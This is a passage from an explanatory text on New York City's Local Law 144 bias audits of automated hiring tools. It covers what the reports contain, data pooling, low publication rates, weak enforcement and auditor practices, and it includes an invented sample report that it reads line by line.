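Suppose a firm has two models that look identical in development and picks one arbitrarily, but a year of real applications shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. It seems unfair to hold the firm liable for the past year, since it could not have known this when it chose, but it now has good reason to switch models. Laufer and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

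## Published audit reports and how people read them

Companies rarely have to publish their audits. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. Since the city began enforcing it in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion have had to post a summary of an independent audit on their websites.

### What a report must contain

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rule that implements it, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The published summary must include:

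- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category
- the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The categories are the two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full report has 23 impact ratios. The categories do not include age or disability.

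The exemption for categories under 2% of the data covers only the impact ratio. The summary must still justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. That ratio may not mean much when a category has few applicants. In the city's sample report, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

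The sample report also contains a mistake. Its race table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, a ratio of 0.97, but the table that combines race and sex shows only 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the race table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. Any reader can check this quickly by adding up the combined categories.

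The law sets no passing score for audits. According to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's results, although they must still obey anti-discrimination laws. A different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles discrimination complaints.

Some tools score each applicant and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI,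 one of the firms that most often conduct these audits.

### Whose data the report describes

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool, and may pool it from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Under the city's guidance, the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. The rule sets no minimum amount of data that an employer must contribute.

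Pooling can therefore hide one employer's results. Suppose a vendor's other clients select 25,000 of 50,000 men and 24,000 of 50,000 women, a ratio of 0.960. A new client selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.40. Adding its data lowers the pooled ratio to 0.959, and the client can post that figure on its website. Pooling can also hide disparities between jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

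If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data. It also bars auditors from inferring race or sex, which rules out methods such as BISG. An employer that never asks applicants for their race can therefore comply with an audit that contains no information about its own applicants.

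### Few employers publish

Groves and colleagues counted only 19 audits published in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* lists 14 reports and 12 notices among 267 employers for the same project. In both counts, about 5% of employers had a report.

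The other 95% may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé score 30% of the weight, and two interviews 35% each, isn't covered. Outsiders can't see those weights, so they can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have stopped using such tools because of the law.

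The published reports are probably not a representative sample either. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers are more likely to post favourable audits, since an unfavourable one could help a plaintiff. Lawyers may even advise a client that ignoring the law is safer than publishing. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one, so a full year could cost as much as $546,500. The advice therefore makes sense only if the employer expects little enforcement.

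### What the published reports contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the reports. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for reports from July 2023 to November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position separately. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published a report.

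| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date of first use | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |

The first row, where half of audits find a low ratio, could be consistent with the study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. A full report has 23 ratios. If each independently had a 4% chance of being 0.8 or below, about 61% of full reports would contain at least one that low. All the low ratios in the 116 audits involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

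The rule divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category, so no ratio should exceed 1. Ratios above 1 appeared mainly because auditors disagreed about which categories could serve as the comparison. If an auditor excludes a small category with a 60% selection rate from the comparison and divides by the next highest rate, 50%, the small category's ratio is 1.2. Every other ratio is also higher than under the rule. A category with a 45% rate, for example, gets 0.90 instead of 0.75.

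Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the type in the rest. Some of the test data had no clear connection to how the tool treats people. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits would show little or no disparity however the tool treated people.

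Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, where different employers' reports contain identical results without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue were probably based on the same analyses. The pooling rules may allow this, but a job seeker comparing JetBlue with Pfizer could mistake one analysis for two.

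Missing group labels were often a bigger problem than any of these. Some audits had more applicants without labels than with them. To see how much this could matter, the researchers recalculated each ratio as if all applicants without labels belonged to the group in question, first with all of them selected and then with none. Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants without labels had the same mix of groups as everyone else. The second figure is more useful because the first assigns the same applicants to every group in turn. Neither figure estimates how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

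Published reports are also hard to track from year to year. Some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. When a report had no version number, they often couldn't tell whether a changed ratio reflected a new model, new applicants or a different choice of data.

### Weak enforcement

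The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

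DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations of the audit rules, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the posting of results. These were not findings of discrimination. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither check could have caught an employer that never published one.

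DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test complaints were misdirected and applicants may not know that a tool scored them. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducted the audits for a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Their firm therefore benefits if employers take the law seriously.

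The rules do not appear to have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the original law and rule. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes larger changes at the agency: a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Most of the priorities it describes concern prices and subscriptions, however, so the agency may not turn to hiring audits first.

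### What auditors think of the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and some worried that the law's loose wording would let companies pick favourable data or comply in name only. Interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The rule bars audits by anyone who helped develop or use the tool or has a financial interest in the vendor or employer, but DCWP does not approve auditors, and a vendor can choose and commission the auditor of its own product.

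These problems predate the New York law. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who worked on or around algorithmic audits and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended requiring companies to disclose key findings, involving people affected by a system in auditing it, and considering accreditation for auditors. New York adopted a version of the disclosure requirement but neither of the other recommendations.

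Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let auditors decide much about access, evidence and interpretation. Some auditors do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a team that has published audits under the law, treats checks of a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of impact ratios. These checks are sensible, because someone has to verify where the numbers came from, but they make audits more expensive.

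Auditors also differ in how they present their conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants had no group labels. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another report, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. Without common guidelines for such verdicts, a pass mostly reflects the auditor's own standards. Gerchick and colleagues recommend guidelines similar to those that financial auditors follow.

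### What readers understand

The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of bias. When it took effect, some news outlets reported that it did, so even some journalists misunderstood what an audit would establish.

Experiments suggest that many people find the measures themselves hard to understand. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha and colleagues explained a fairness rule, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, to members of the public and then tested whether they could apply it. Comprehension varied by rule, and participants with more education tended to score higher. People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less, so public approval of a fairness measure in a survey may partly reflect misunderstanding.

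Participants in those experiments had the rule explained to them. Someone reading a New York report gets a table, often with no explanation, and must work out which comparison matters. The experiments probably overstate how well job seekers would understand a real report, although an employment lawyer or a regulator would understand it better.

Readers may also have different priorities from auditors. Alexander and colleagues investigate whether the cases people would prioritise depend on the size of the disparity and the type of activity it affects. Most audit rules presuppose that they do by focusing on large gaps in high-stakes settings such as hiring.

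### Reading a report line by line

This invented report covers a tool that selects applicants for interviews. It has only four racial groups to keep it short. The auditor used historical data from 12 employers for all jobs in 2025. The race or sex of another 1,000 applicants was unknown. The employer that posted the report has used the tool since March 2024. The auditor wrote in the summary that the tool "passed".

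| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,522 | 1,238 | 49.1% | 1.00 |
| Women | 2,478 | 1,129 | 45.6% | 0.93 |
| White | 2,700 | 1,337 | 49.5% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 1,160 | 557 | 48.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 1,100 | 456 | 41.5% | 0.84 |
| Native American | 40 | 17 | 42.5% | Omitted (under 2%) |
| White men | 1,400 | 700 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,300 | 637 | 49.0% | 0.98 |
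| Asian men | 600 | 288 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
| Asian women | 560 | 269 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 500 | 240 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 600 | 216 | 36.0% | 0.72 |
| Native American men | 22 | 10 | 45.5% | Omitted (under 2%) |
| Native American women | 18 | 7 | 38.9% | Omitted (under 2%) |

| Entry | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 12 employers, all jobs | The rates describe real decisions | That this employer, or any one job, has similar rates |
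| In use since March 2024 | The tool was in use throughout 2025 | That the vendor never changed the model |
| Men and women | Women's rate was 3.5 points lower, a gap too large to blame on chance (z = 2.5) | That women of every race did slightly worse |
| White and Asian | The gap is 1.5 points, which chance could explain | That Asian applicants fare equally well in every job |
| Black | Black applicants' rate was 8 points below white applicants' (z = 4.5), despite a ratio above 0.8 | That the disparity is acceptable, or that it affects Black men and women alike |
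| Native American (all three rows) | The omitted ratio for the whole group is 0.86 | Whether there is a disparity, since the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.23 |
| White women, Asian men and women, Black men | All have rates within two points of white men's | That the tool judges their qualifications accurately |
| Black women | They were selected far less often than white men (z = 5.8) | That the model caused the gap, or that it is unlawful |
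| 1,000 unknown | One in six applicants is missing from the table | How many of them the tool selected |
| "Passed" | The auditor's own standard was met | That the city approved the tool, or that a court would |

The most important entry is the low rate for Black women. It accounts for most of the gap between Black and white applicants and most of the gap between women and men, yet the ratios for Black applicants and for women are both above 0.8. The 95% interval for Black women's ratio is 0.64 to 0.81, so their true ratio could also be slightly above 0.8.

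Pooling data across employers could have produced this gap by itself if Black women applied more often to the employers with the lowest selection rates. To check this, a reader would need the rates for each employer and job, which the law doesn't require the company to publish.

The 1,000 applicants whose race is unknown could raise or lower the ratio for Black applicants. If 22% of them are Black, as among applicants whose race is known, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.03, assuming white applicants' selection rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for applicants of unknown race, which would narrow this range and complement the nine disclosures that Tomar proposes.
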